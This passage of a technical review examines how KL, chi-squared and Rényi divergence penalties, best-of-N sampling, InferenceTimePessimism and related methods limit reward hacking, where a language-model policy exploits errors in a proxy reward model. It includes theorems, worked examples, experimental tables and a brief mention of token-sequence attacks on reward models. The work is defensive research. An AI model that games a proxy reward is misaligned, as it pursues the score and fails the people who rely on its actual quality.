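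Two later papers give better guarantees for KL than this comparison might suggest. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, also study learning from a fixed dataset drawn from π0. They measure success by the penalized objective, reward minus β times the divergence, and ask how many observations are needed to get within ε of its maximum.

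- With a KL penalty, about (coverage)/(βε) observations are enough, where the coverage is that of the single best policy for the penalized objective. The method has to be pessimistic: it subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each reward estimate before optimizing. They also prove that no method can avoid multiplying by a coverage coefficient in the worst case.
- With a χ² penalty, about 1/(βε) observations are enough. Coverage doesn't matter, and the method can use the plain reward estimate.

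Their simulations are consistent with this. When they changed π0 so that it covered the best policy less well, the results got worse under KL but hardly changed under χ².

The χ² result still depends on coverage through the choice of β. The penalized objective gives up some reward to stay close to π0. To compete with a policy π′ on true reward, the developer has to choose a β that keeps the penalty on π′ to about ε. For a penalty of βχ²/2, this means a β of about 2ε/χ²(π′). Then 1/(βε) is about χ²(π′)/(2ε²), which depends on both coverage and the square of ε, as in Theorem 3.1.

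The KL result is a more serious objection to the case against KL, because it shows that a KL penalty can work when the data cover only one policy, provided that the pessimism comes from something else. A short argument extends this to the true reward. If every marked-down estimate is at or below the true reward, the policy's true reward is at least its estimated reward. Because the policy maximizes the penalized estimate, its estimated reward is at least that of π′ minus β·KL(π′). The policy's true reward therefore falls short of that of π′ by at most the amount the method marked down π′ plus the penalty on π′.

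The remaining argument for χ² is that it provides pessimism, which KL alone doesn't, without requiring an explicit estimate of how uncertain the reward is for every possible response. According to Huang and colleagues, nobody can faithfully compute the uncertainty allowance used in an earlier, explicitly pessimistic method for a large language model. Zhao and colleagues point to heuristics that approximate such an allowance for neural networks, but they tested their own method only on small simulated problems and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits.

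KL looks better still when people keep labelling new responses during training. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that produces two responses in each of T rounds and finds out which one people prefer. The total shortfall on the penalized objective grows only as log T, both for KL and for the mixture of χ² and KL. The mixture has a smaller constant in the bound and had a smaller shortfall in a simulation with ten possible responses. But each penalty defines its own objective, and a stronger penalty keeps all good policies closer to π0, so a smaller shortfall under the mixture doesn't necessarily mean a higher true reward. Coverage matters less in this setting because the policy's own responses become data. If the policy starts to favour a response that the reward estimate overrates, people will soon compare that response with others, and their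 labels will correct the estimate.

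## Chi-squared regularization when choosing among samples

A developer who can't retrain a model can still draw several responses and choose one. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues study how good that choice can be when the reward model is imperfect. For a given prompt, the developer draws N responses from a fixed model π0 and sees a proxy reward between 0 and R for each. The developer knows only the mean square of the proxy error under π0, ε² = σ² + μ². The *regret* of a selection method is how far its average true reward falls below that of a comparison policy π′ with coverage coefficient C.

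### A limit on every selection method

Proposition 2.3 concerns any selection method at all, with any number of samples. For every C from 16 up to the largest coverage coefficient that any policy has, there is a true reward, a proxy with mean squared error ε², and a comparison policy with coverage of at most C, such that

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²).

In the proof, the proxy gives every response the same score, so it can't guide the method's choice of distribution. If the method produces a distribution far from π0 in χ², the true reward may be low on exactly the responses that the method made more likely, and π0 itself would have done better. If the distribution is close to π0, the true reward may be high on responses that π0 rarely gives, and a policy that favours those would have done better. In both cases the true reward and the proxy differ little on average under π0, because the large differences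 are on rare responses.

For example, suppose ε² is 0.0025 and π0 gives some response 1% of the time. The proxy could be wrong by 0.5 about that response and exactly right about all the others. A policy that always gives this response has C = 100, so √(C · ε²) is 0.5. The developer can't tell from the mean squared error whether the proxy overrates or underrates the response.

The quantity √(C · ε²) is also the uncentred variance bound on the mean error under π′. So when the developer knows only the mean squared error, no method can remove the dependence on χ². A developer can avoid this limit only by knowing more about the error or by changing the goal, and later papers try both. The limit applies to the worst case, though, and Huang and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality.

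### Why best-of-N improves and then declines

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is large enough compared with C, and up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

The first term is the risk that the batch contains nothing as good as what π′ would produce. If the density ratio of π′ never exceeded M, someone who knew π′ could imitate it closely by choosing from a batch of a few times M responses. Best-of-N takes the highest-scoring response in the same batch, so its proxy reward is at least as high as the imitator's. A policy with coverage C can have larger density ratios, but it produces responses with a ratio above M at most C/M of the time. The part of π′ that can't be imitated therefore shrinks as N grows.

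The second term is the error that best-of-N can exploit. It never makes a response more than N times as likely, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N, and the variance bound limits its mean error to √(N · ε²). (The exact coefficient from the section on budgets is about N/2, which would lower this term by a factor of √2.)

An invented example with three responses has both effects. Its mean squared error is 0.00225.

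| Response | Probability under π0 | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.895 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Overrated | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 |

| N | 1 | 10 | 36 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With 36 samples, the batch very likely contains the good response and probably doesn't contain the overrated one. With 1,000 samples, it almost always contains both, and the proxy gives the overrated one a higher score.

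N must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to limit the exploited error. The best choice of N gives a regret of about the cube root of R · C · ε², ignoring logarithms, instead of the square root of C · ε². To halve the regret, the developer would then need to make the mean squared error eight times smaller, compared with four times at the square-root rate. Huang and colleagues also prove that for every N there are cases in which best-of-N does no better than the cube-root rate, even though C is small, so a tighter analysis could not remove the gap.

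Best-of-N does reach the square-root rate, up to a logarithm, under a stronger condition. Let C∞ be the largest density ratio of π′. If N is about C∞ · log(R/ε), the regret is at most about √(C∞ · ε² · log(R/ε)). This is nearly optimal when C∞ is close to C, as it is for tasks with right and wrong answers. If π0 is right with probability p, the policy that samples only from its right answers has a density ratio of 1/p on each of them, so C and C∞ both equal 1/p. In the three-response example, C = C∞ = 10 for the policy that always gives the good response.

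C∞ can also be far larger than C. In one of Huang and colleagues' constructions, π0 gives response number i with probability 3/4^i, and π′ multiplies this probability by 2^i/3 up to a cut-off and by a constant after it. With a cut-off of 30, C is 11 but C∞ is about a billion. Huang and colleagues regard this construction as closer to how language models work, because a model's probabilities are exponentials of its internal scores.

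### Sampling from the chi-squared policy

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses separate settings for the two jobs: N for the amount of computing and β for the distance from π0. It aims at the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus β·χ²/2, the penalty from χ²-preference optimization without the KL part. The density ratio of this target policy is

w = (proxy reward − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative,

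where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the clipped straight line from the section on the variance bound. The developer can't compute λ exactly without knowing the scores of all possible responses, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample:

1. Draw N responses from π0 and score them.
2. Find the λ for which w averages 1 over the batch. The algorithm first tries the average score minus β, which is right if no response needs clipping. If that λ is above the lowest score, it gives the lowest-scoring responses zero weight and recalculates, and repeats this until λ fits. Most of the work is sorting the scores.
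3. Set M = (R − λ)/β, the density ratio of a response with the highest possible score.
4. Go through a batch of N responses one by one and accept each with probability w/M. Return the first accepted response.
5. If the algorithm accepts none, return one more draw from π0.

Step 4 is rejection sampling, a standard way to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another. On average it accepts one response in M, and M is at most about R/β + 1, so a small multiple of R/β samples is usually enough. With a KL penalty, rejection sampling could require impractically many samples, because that penalty allows the exponentially large density ratios described in the previous section.

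In the example, setting β to √(ε²/C), as the theory suggests, gives β = 0.015 and λ = 0.76. The target policy gives the good response 92% of the time and the overrated one 8%, so its average true reward is 0.96. It makes the overrated response 16 times as likely as π0 does, while best-of-1,000 makes it 199 times as likely.

This target depends only on β. More samples only improve the estimate of λ and make step 4 less likely to end without an accepted response. Huang and colleagues call the method *scaling-monotonic*, but they prove only that its regret stays below a fixed limit once N is large enough. Below that limit, the regret can still increase as N grows.

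The limit, up to a constant, is

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β,

and the best β reduces this to about √(C · ε²), the same rate as the lower bound. The constants are reasonable too. For the target policy itself, the argument from the previous section limits the regret to σ√χ² + βχ²/2 + σ²/(2β), where χ² is that of π′. With β = σ/√χ² this is 2σ√χ², which is never more than eight times the lower bound.

The method needs somewhat more computing than best-of-N. It uses about R√C/ε samples, times a logarithm, so halving ε roughly doubles the number. Best-of-N at its best N needs only about ε^(−2/3) for the same C and R. Some of the extra sampling is unavoidable, because Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases any method that draws N samples, with N below about 1/ε, has a regret of at least roughly 1/N. As with χPO, the best β depends on quantities that a developer seldom knows.

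### Experiments

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly drew smaller batches from them. They mainly compare best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at the same number of samples and the best β. Each cell below gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to π0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-8,192. The standard errors are about 1 to 2 points.

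| Base model | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 does worse than a single random sample for all four policies. InferenceTimePessimism prevents this, but gains at most about 5%. With the two larger reward models, the methods mostly perform about equally, except that best-of-N does clearly better with ARMO-RM and Mistral-7B.

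The other tasks were college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and 512 competition problems from MATH. Of the 44 combinations of task, base model and reward model, InferenceTimePessimism has the higher average in 28, best-of-8,192 in 15, and one is a tie. Nearly all of InferenceTimePessimism's advantage comes from the weaker reward models. It is ahead in 20 of 22 combinations with OASST and Gemma-RM, but in only 8 of 22 with Llama-RM and ARMO-RM. The largest differences are for Mistral-7B on MATH. With OASST, accuracy changes by 10% under InferenceTimePessimism and −20% under best-of-8,192, and with ARMO-RM it changes by 91% and 102%. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, especially on MMLU, where the standard errors are 5 to 11 points.

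This comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism, because it uses the best β while best-of-N has to use all 8,192 samples. When Huang and colleagues also chose N well, the two methods performed about equally. They expected this for tasks with right and wrong answers, where C equals C∞. The theoretical advantage should appear when quality varies by degree, for example when a judge grades the whole proof and not only the final answer. Their one test of that kind, on 128 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval 2, was too noisy to show whether either method was better.

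The practical case for the χ² method is that a developer can use a large N without knowing where best-of-N would start to decline. With Mistral-7B, accuracy declined less than under best-of-N for a fairly wide range of β, but avoiding the decline entirely usually took some tuning of β. A synthetic test in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows a similar pattern for a pessimistic rule that chooses among responses that have passed an imperfect safety check. With 8,192 samples, the rule picked an unsafe response 15% of the time at β = 0.02, 4% at β = 0.1 and 1.5% at β = 1. At β = 1, the rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N.

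### Is the chi-squared penalty too cautious?

Several later papers argue that it is. Hsu and colleagues compared the methods with up to 1,024 samples and found that InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Their own method, Best-of-Tails, chooses a penalty between KL and χ² for each prompt, moving towards χ² when many scores are close to the maximum. It reached higher true rewards without declining.

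However, they describe the χ² policy as giving each response a weight of 1 + (proxy reward)/λ, where λ is now the strength of the penalty, and then rescaling. This matches the exact solution only when β is at least as large as the average score. For example, if all the scores lie between 0.5 and 1, such a policy can never make a response more than twice as likely, however weak the penalty. The exact solution has no such limit, because the λ in that solution rises towards the top scores as β falls. If the experiments used the simplified weights, they made the χ² method look more conservative than it is.

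Adam Block, a co-author of the original paper, has since co-written two papers that propose alternatives. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that a χ² penalty treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their method, *caution*, estimates the uncertainty of each score using a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from π0. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score and choose the response with the highest result.

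They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST. The table gives the accuracy in percent at the best N and at N = 512. The last column shows the accuracy of picking the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model.

| Task | Best-of-N | Caution | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
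| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution beats even the best choice of N, which InferenceTimePessimism mostly failed to do in the original experiments. But Yu and colleagues had trained the network on GSM8K responses, and on the two harder tasks the reward model only made things worse. Part of the benefit may also come from formatting, since their example of a wrong answer that caution rejects had a high reward but didn't follow the required answer format. These results compare caution with best-of-N rather than with the χ² method, so they are only indirect evidence that χ² is too conservative.

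Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, change the goal instead. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats a random response from π0. They measure the reward model's quality by how often it misjudges which of two random responses from π0 is better. A rare response with an enormous true reward can change the average reward a lot, but each comparison it wins counts the same as any other win. The cases that make best-of-N suboptimal for average reward therefore matter little for win rate, and Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithm. Its performance still declines if N is too large.

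To prevent the decline, Sriraman and Block pick at random from the top 1/M of the N responses and keep M fixed as N grows. This is a quantilizer with f = 1/M, though they derive it from a different penalty. In the three-response example with M = 10, the quantilizer gives the good response 95% of the time, for a true reward of 0.975, slightly more than the χ² policy's 0.96. They also construct cases where the χ² method's win-rate regret, even with the best β, exceeds the quantilizer's by an arbitrarily large factor. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a developer can tune N.

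Tuning N requires some measurements of the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a tuning procedure, HedgeTune, which clearly beat standard best-of-N in its experiments. Gui and colleagues choose a cap on N using half of the labelled data for a task and check it on the other half. They also prove that if the true reward rises and then falls just once as the proxy's ranking of a response increases, the average true reward under best-of-N has at most one peak. A developer can then raise N until another sample stops helping, because no larger N will do better.

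Their experiments suggest that many developers won't need even this. They had four reward models score 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B per problem on GSM8K and MATH-500. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight accuracy curves had a statistically clear decline. The one clear decline came when they hid the questions. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the answers selected by one reward model peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256.

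## Rényi-regularized training under heavy-tailed rewards

The methods in the last three sections penalize χ², which carries the same information as the Rényi divergence of order 2. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Generalization for RLHF and SGLD*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model with Rényi penalties of every whole-number order up to 10. They prove guarantees for errors whose tails are too heavy for the KL bound but lighter than any power law. (The paper also circulates as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*.)

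### Sub-Weibull tails

An error X is *sub-Weibull* with tail parameter θ if, for some scale K and every t ≥ 0,

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ).

As before, θ is 2 for normal errors, 1 for exponential ones and below 1 for heavy tails. (Some authors, including Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-Weibull distributions*, use θ for the inverse of this number.)

An error X that exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), the case θ = 1/2, has mean 2 and standard deviation 4.5. It exceeds 100 once in 22,000 outputs, while the power law with a = 3 does so once in a million. But it exceeds 10,000 about once in 10⁴³ outputs, while the power law does so once in a trillion. The average of exp(tX) is infinite for every positive t, because tx eventually outgrows √x.

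Vladimirova and colleagues prove that the tail condition holds exactly when the q-th root of the q-th moment grows no faster than q^(1/θ). Every moment is therefore finite. The lognormal's moments are also finite, but their q-th roots grow exponentially in q, so it fails the condition for every θ.

The sum of two sub-Weibull quantities is sub-Weibull with the heavier of the two tails, even if the quantities are dependent. This helps a designer who can measure the proxy reward but not its error. If the proxy and the true reward are both sub-Weibull with parameter θ, so is the error.

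### A divergence that keeps pace with the error

A KL limit fails for heavy-tailed errors because log w grows too slowly. If the tail under π0 is exp(−x^θ) and a policy produces errors above x with a small fixed probability, log w is about x^θ for those outputs. This grows more slowly than x when θ is below 1.

Zhang and colleagues therefore raise the logarithm to the power 1/θ, which turns x^θ back into x. Their *shifted-log divergence* is the average under π0 of

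w · (log(w + A))^(1/θ),

or equivalently the average of (log(w + A))^(1/θ) under π. With θ = 1 and A = 0 it would be KL. In the example with θ = 1/2, let π produce errors above 10,000 one time in a thousand. The mean error rises by about 10 and KL is only 0.09 nats, but these outputs add 8.7 to the shifted-log divergence. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is 86 nats.

A lemma links this divergence to averages. For any non-negative quantity r,

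mean of r under π ≤ 2^(1/θ) · (shifted-log divergence) + mean of exp(r^θ) under π0.

The proof bounds w·r for each output and then averages under π0. If r is at most (2·log(w + A))^(1/θ), the first term bounds w·r. Otherwise, w + A is less than exp(r^θ/2). If r is also below exp(r^θ/2), then w·r is below exp(r^θ), which is the second term. But for small θ, a moderate r can exceed exp(r^θ/2), so A has to be large enough to handle these values. The method adapts a lemma from *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Chu and Raginsky, 2023) and does not use the moment-generating function of r.

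The proof sets A to 9,216 for θ = 1/2 and to about 7 trillion for θ = 1/4. These values are larger than necessary. For θ = 1/2, checking the inequality directly shows that A = 11 is enough.

### The guarantee at a fixed budget

The shifted-log divergence is at most (D + c)^(1/θ), where D is the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 and c is a constant. For θ below 1 and orders of 2 or more, c = log(1 + A). (Orders between 1 and 2 have a larger constant.) Combining this with the lemma gives Theorem 5.2, which for the proxy error becomes

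exploited error ≤ s · (2^(1/θ) · (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2).

Here s is a scale for which the average of exp((|X − μ|/s)^θ) under π0 is at most 2. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for the proxy reward, where it limits the whole proxy gain, including any real improvement, so a designer concerned with reward errors needs the version above.

The limit is finite at any fixed Rényi budget D and grows as D^(1/θ), but the constants are very large. The next table applies the theorem to the example with θ = 1/2, for which s is about 4.9. The policy samples only from the fraction e^(−D) of outputs with the largest errors, so its Rényi divergence is D at every order. The moment column applies the Rényi form of Hölder's inequality to X − μ, using the best q ≥ 2.

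| D (nats) | Exploited error | Variance bound | Best moment bound | Theorem 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 35 | 54 | 45 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 120 | 660 | 146 | 7,200 |
| 20 | 440 | 98,500 | 503 | 16,800 |

Using A = 11 would lower the first entry in the last column to about 250, which is still far too high. The theorem's bound also stays above zero when π = π0, because the shifted-log divergence is positive there.

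The moment bound gives the same growth with much better constants. Under the condition of Vladimirova and colleagues, the moment factor grows like q^(1/θ), and choosing q in proportion to D keeps the divergence factor constant. The sub-Weibull assumption is therefore useful, but a designer can use it through Hölder's inequality without the new divergence.

Zhang and colleagues also test a related bound for choices that depend on random data, using an example with θ = 1/2. Their best bound is about 72, much tighter than the 832 from a standard method, but the exact value is at most 0.18.

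### Best-of-N

Theorem 5.3 covers best-of-N sampling. It assumes that the reward is sub-Weibull and that, given its reward, the selected response has the same distribution as under π0. The Rényi divergence of order p is then at most

log(N^p / (p(N − 1) + 1)) / (p − 1),

which is never more than log N. At order 2 this agrees with the χ² formula from the section on budgets. Substituting log N for D shows that the reward rises by at most a constant times (log N)^(1/θ) once N is large. The rate is the best possible, since the expected maximum of N Weibull variables grows at exactly this speed.

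Finite variance alone allows growth like √(N/2). The table compares the two, in standard deviations, when the proxy ranks outputs by their errors.

| N | Variance bound | Power law, a = 3 (exact) | θ = 1/2 (exact) | Theorem 5.3, θ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 580 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 14 | 12 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 707 | 155 | 46 | 2,200 |

With 19 samples, the sub-Weibull error is worse than the power-law error and close to the variance bound. A designer who tolerates an error of up to 3σ could allow 22 samples if they knew the exact distribution, or 19 if they knew only the variance. The lighter tail matters at large N, but because of its constants, Theorem 5.3 itself improves on the variance bound only above roughly ten million samples.

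Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids the severe failures of KL-regularized training. This conclusion depends on using best-of-N every time. Their example of KL failing, translated into policies, uses best-of-N with probability 1/log N and otherwise returns an ordinary sample. Its KL is always below 1 nat, but for the error with θ = 1/2, the exploited error rises from 8 at N = 1,000 to 15 at N = 1 million and 29 at N = 1 trillion.

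### Limits and penalties

Under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order p, the policy with the highest proxy reward has a density ratio proportional to

(proxy reward − t)^(1/(p − 1)), or zero below the threshold t.

At order 2 this is the clipped straight line of the earlier sections. At order 10 it is a ninth root, so a response that exceeds the threshold by 1,000 times as much as another gets only about twice its density ratio. As the order rises further, all responses above the threshold get the same ratio, and the policy becomes a quantilizer. (If the budget is large enough, the best policy gives only responses with the maximum reward.)

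The experiments maximize the proxy reward minus β·D, with β fixed, instead of limiting D. Theorem 5.2 does not guarantee that this is safe. In the example with θ = 1/2, sampling from the top fraction e^(−D) raises the mean by D² + 2D but adds only βD to the penalty. For any β, the policy can therefore increase the objective without limit by moving further from π0. A penalty on χ² prevents this, since χ² is e^D − 1 for the same policy and grows faster than any power of D. A developer who uses a Rényi penalty still has to monitor the divergence and stop training when it reaches the budget.

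### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to follow instructions, and used the result as π0. Their proxy was a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on hh-rlhf, a public set of human comparisons between chatbot responses. A stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 1.7 billion parameters, served as a substitute for the true reward and was not used in training.

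They optimized the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which here samples four responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. They trained for up to 1,500 steps and evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps. β was 1 throughout.

Because common reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, Zhang and colleagues modified the rewards to make their tails heavy. In one method, they raised the absolute value of each standardized reward to a power κ and kept its sign. At κ = 8, a reward of 3 becomes 6,561, while 0.5 becomes 0.004. If the original reward is sub-Gaussian, the new one is sub-Weibull with θ = 2/κ. In the other method, they added mean-zero Weibull noise with shape parameter θ.

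| Source of heavy tails | Settings | Orders tried | Reward from the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the reward | κ = 1, 6, 8, 10 | KL and 2 to 10 | KL: rises, then collapses when κ is above 1. Orders 2 to 10: usually rises, then levels off |
| Added noise | shape 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Usually rises, then levels off |

With KL regularization, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the other reward collapsed, but with Rényi regularization of orders 2 to 10, the two rewards rose together. The paper presents these results as curves and describes the same pattern for all nine orders, so it gives little reason to choose one order over another.

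Another experiment used attacks that manipulate token sequences directly instead of writing persuasive text. The heavy tails here came from weaknesses in the reward model, and Zhang and colleagues take the results to suggest that Rényi penalties are relevant to such weaknesses too. The theory gives a good reason to expect this. A KL divergence of 13.35 nats was enough for a policy to produce Kwa and colleagues' best string 1% of the time. Limiting the order-2 Rényi divergence to 13.35 nats would keep that string's probability below about e^(−663).

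### Whether the comparison with KL is fair

The KL run that collapsed used β = 1, which had not been tuned. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, and KL is the order-1 case, so at the same β every order above 1 penalizes at least as strongly as KL. A larger β might have prevented the collapse under KL as well. The comparison of χ²-preference optimization with DPO had the same problem, and when Laidlaw and colleagues tuned both penalties for their language model, the gap between them was small. The collapse is therefore good evidence that KL with β = 1 was too weak for these rewards, but only weak evidence that the order of the divergence matters.

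The noise test cannot settle the question, because it uses only Rényi orders of 2 and above and has no KL run. It also may not test reward hacking. The noise has mean zero for every response, so if it is redrawn at each scoring, average rewards don't change and the policy has nothing to exploit. The noise does make training harder, since at a shape of 0.2 its standard deviation is about 1,900 times its scale parameter.

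A different weakness of the power transformation is that it keeps the proxy's ranking of responses. The largest errors therefore fall on the responses that the proxy already scored highest, many of which may be good. A dangerous heavy tail would instead give enormous scores to a few bad responses.

GRPO may also have removed the extreme values. Its usual form standardizes the scores in each group, so with four responses no score can exceed 1.73. If the experiments used this form, the transformation mostly changed how credit was divided among the four responses, giving nearly all of it to the most extreme one.

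### Estimating high-order divergences

A developer can calculate w for any sampled response from the probabilities that the two models assign to it. But the Rényi divergence of order p depends on the average of w^(p − 1) under π, and at high orders a few very rare responses account for almost all of that average.

The problem is severe for the earlier example of a text with 100 two-way word choices, each shifted from 50% to about 66%. The third column gives the number of sampled texts at which the standard error of the required average equals the average.

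| Divergence | True value (nats) | Texts needed | Typical estimate from 16 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 5.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Order 1.25 | 6.3 | 1 | 6 |
| Order 2 | 9.5 | 1,300 | 8 |
| Order 10 | 22.8 | 10¹⁸ | 10 |

At order 10, nearly all of the average comes from texts that choose the favoured word at least 99 times, and fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of the policy's texts do so. Any realistic sample misses them, so the estimate is noisy and almost always too low. With only one response per prompt, the estimate for that prompt is log w whatever the order. Zhang and colleagues estimated divergences on 16 prompts at each evaluation. If they averaged over sampled responses in this way, their curves for high orders understate how far the policy had moved.

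One way to avoid the problem is to calculate the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions exactly at each position and add up the results. In this example, the sum equals the divergence of the whole response because the choices are independent. When later choices depend on earlier ones, the average of these sums still equals that divergence for KL, but generally not for other Rényi orders.

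The same multiplication over steps also degrades gradients. *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization* (Geffner and Domke, 2020) studies how to fit one distribution to another by minimizing divergences from a family that includes KL and χ². For distributions with independent dimensions, the paper proves that every additional dimension on which the two differ multiplies the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio by a factor below 1, except under KL. In simulations with 128 dimensions, minimizing KL converged in about 30 optimization steps, while the other divergences made hardly any progress in 1,000, even with 10,000 samples per gradient. The gradient estimators work only for continuous variables, so these numbers do not apply to text.

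Estimation is even harder when the developer cannot calculate w, as with an agent's occupancy measures. Skorski (2017), in *On the Complexity of Estimating Renyi Divergences*, assumes that the reference distribution is known and the other is not. For orders above 1, no method has a general upper limit on the number of samples it needs, because that number depends on events that are rare under the reference. *Function-space regularized Rényi divergences* (2022) reports that a standard estimator did extremely poorly even on one-dimensional normal distributions, though an alternative had much lower variance. *Deviation Inequalities for Rényi Divergence Estimators via Variational Expression* (2025) proves error guarantees for two kinds of estimator and applies one of them to checking privacy protections.

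For sub-Weibull errors, a developer has little reason to accept these difficulties. Every order above 1 gives a finite guarantee. In Theorem 5.2, an order above 2 never gives a tighter bound than order 2, because the constant is the same and the divergence is at least as large. Zhang and colleagues tried only whole-number orders. An order such as 1.25, which most of the reported χ²-preference runs effectively used, would still control any error with a finite fifth moment, and in the example above it is about as easy to estimate as KL.
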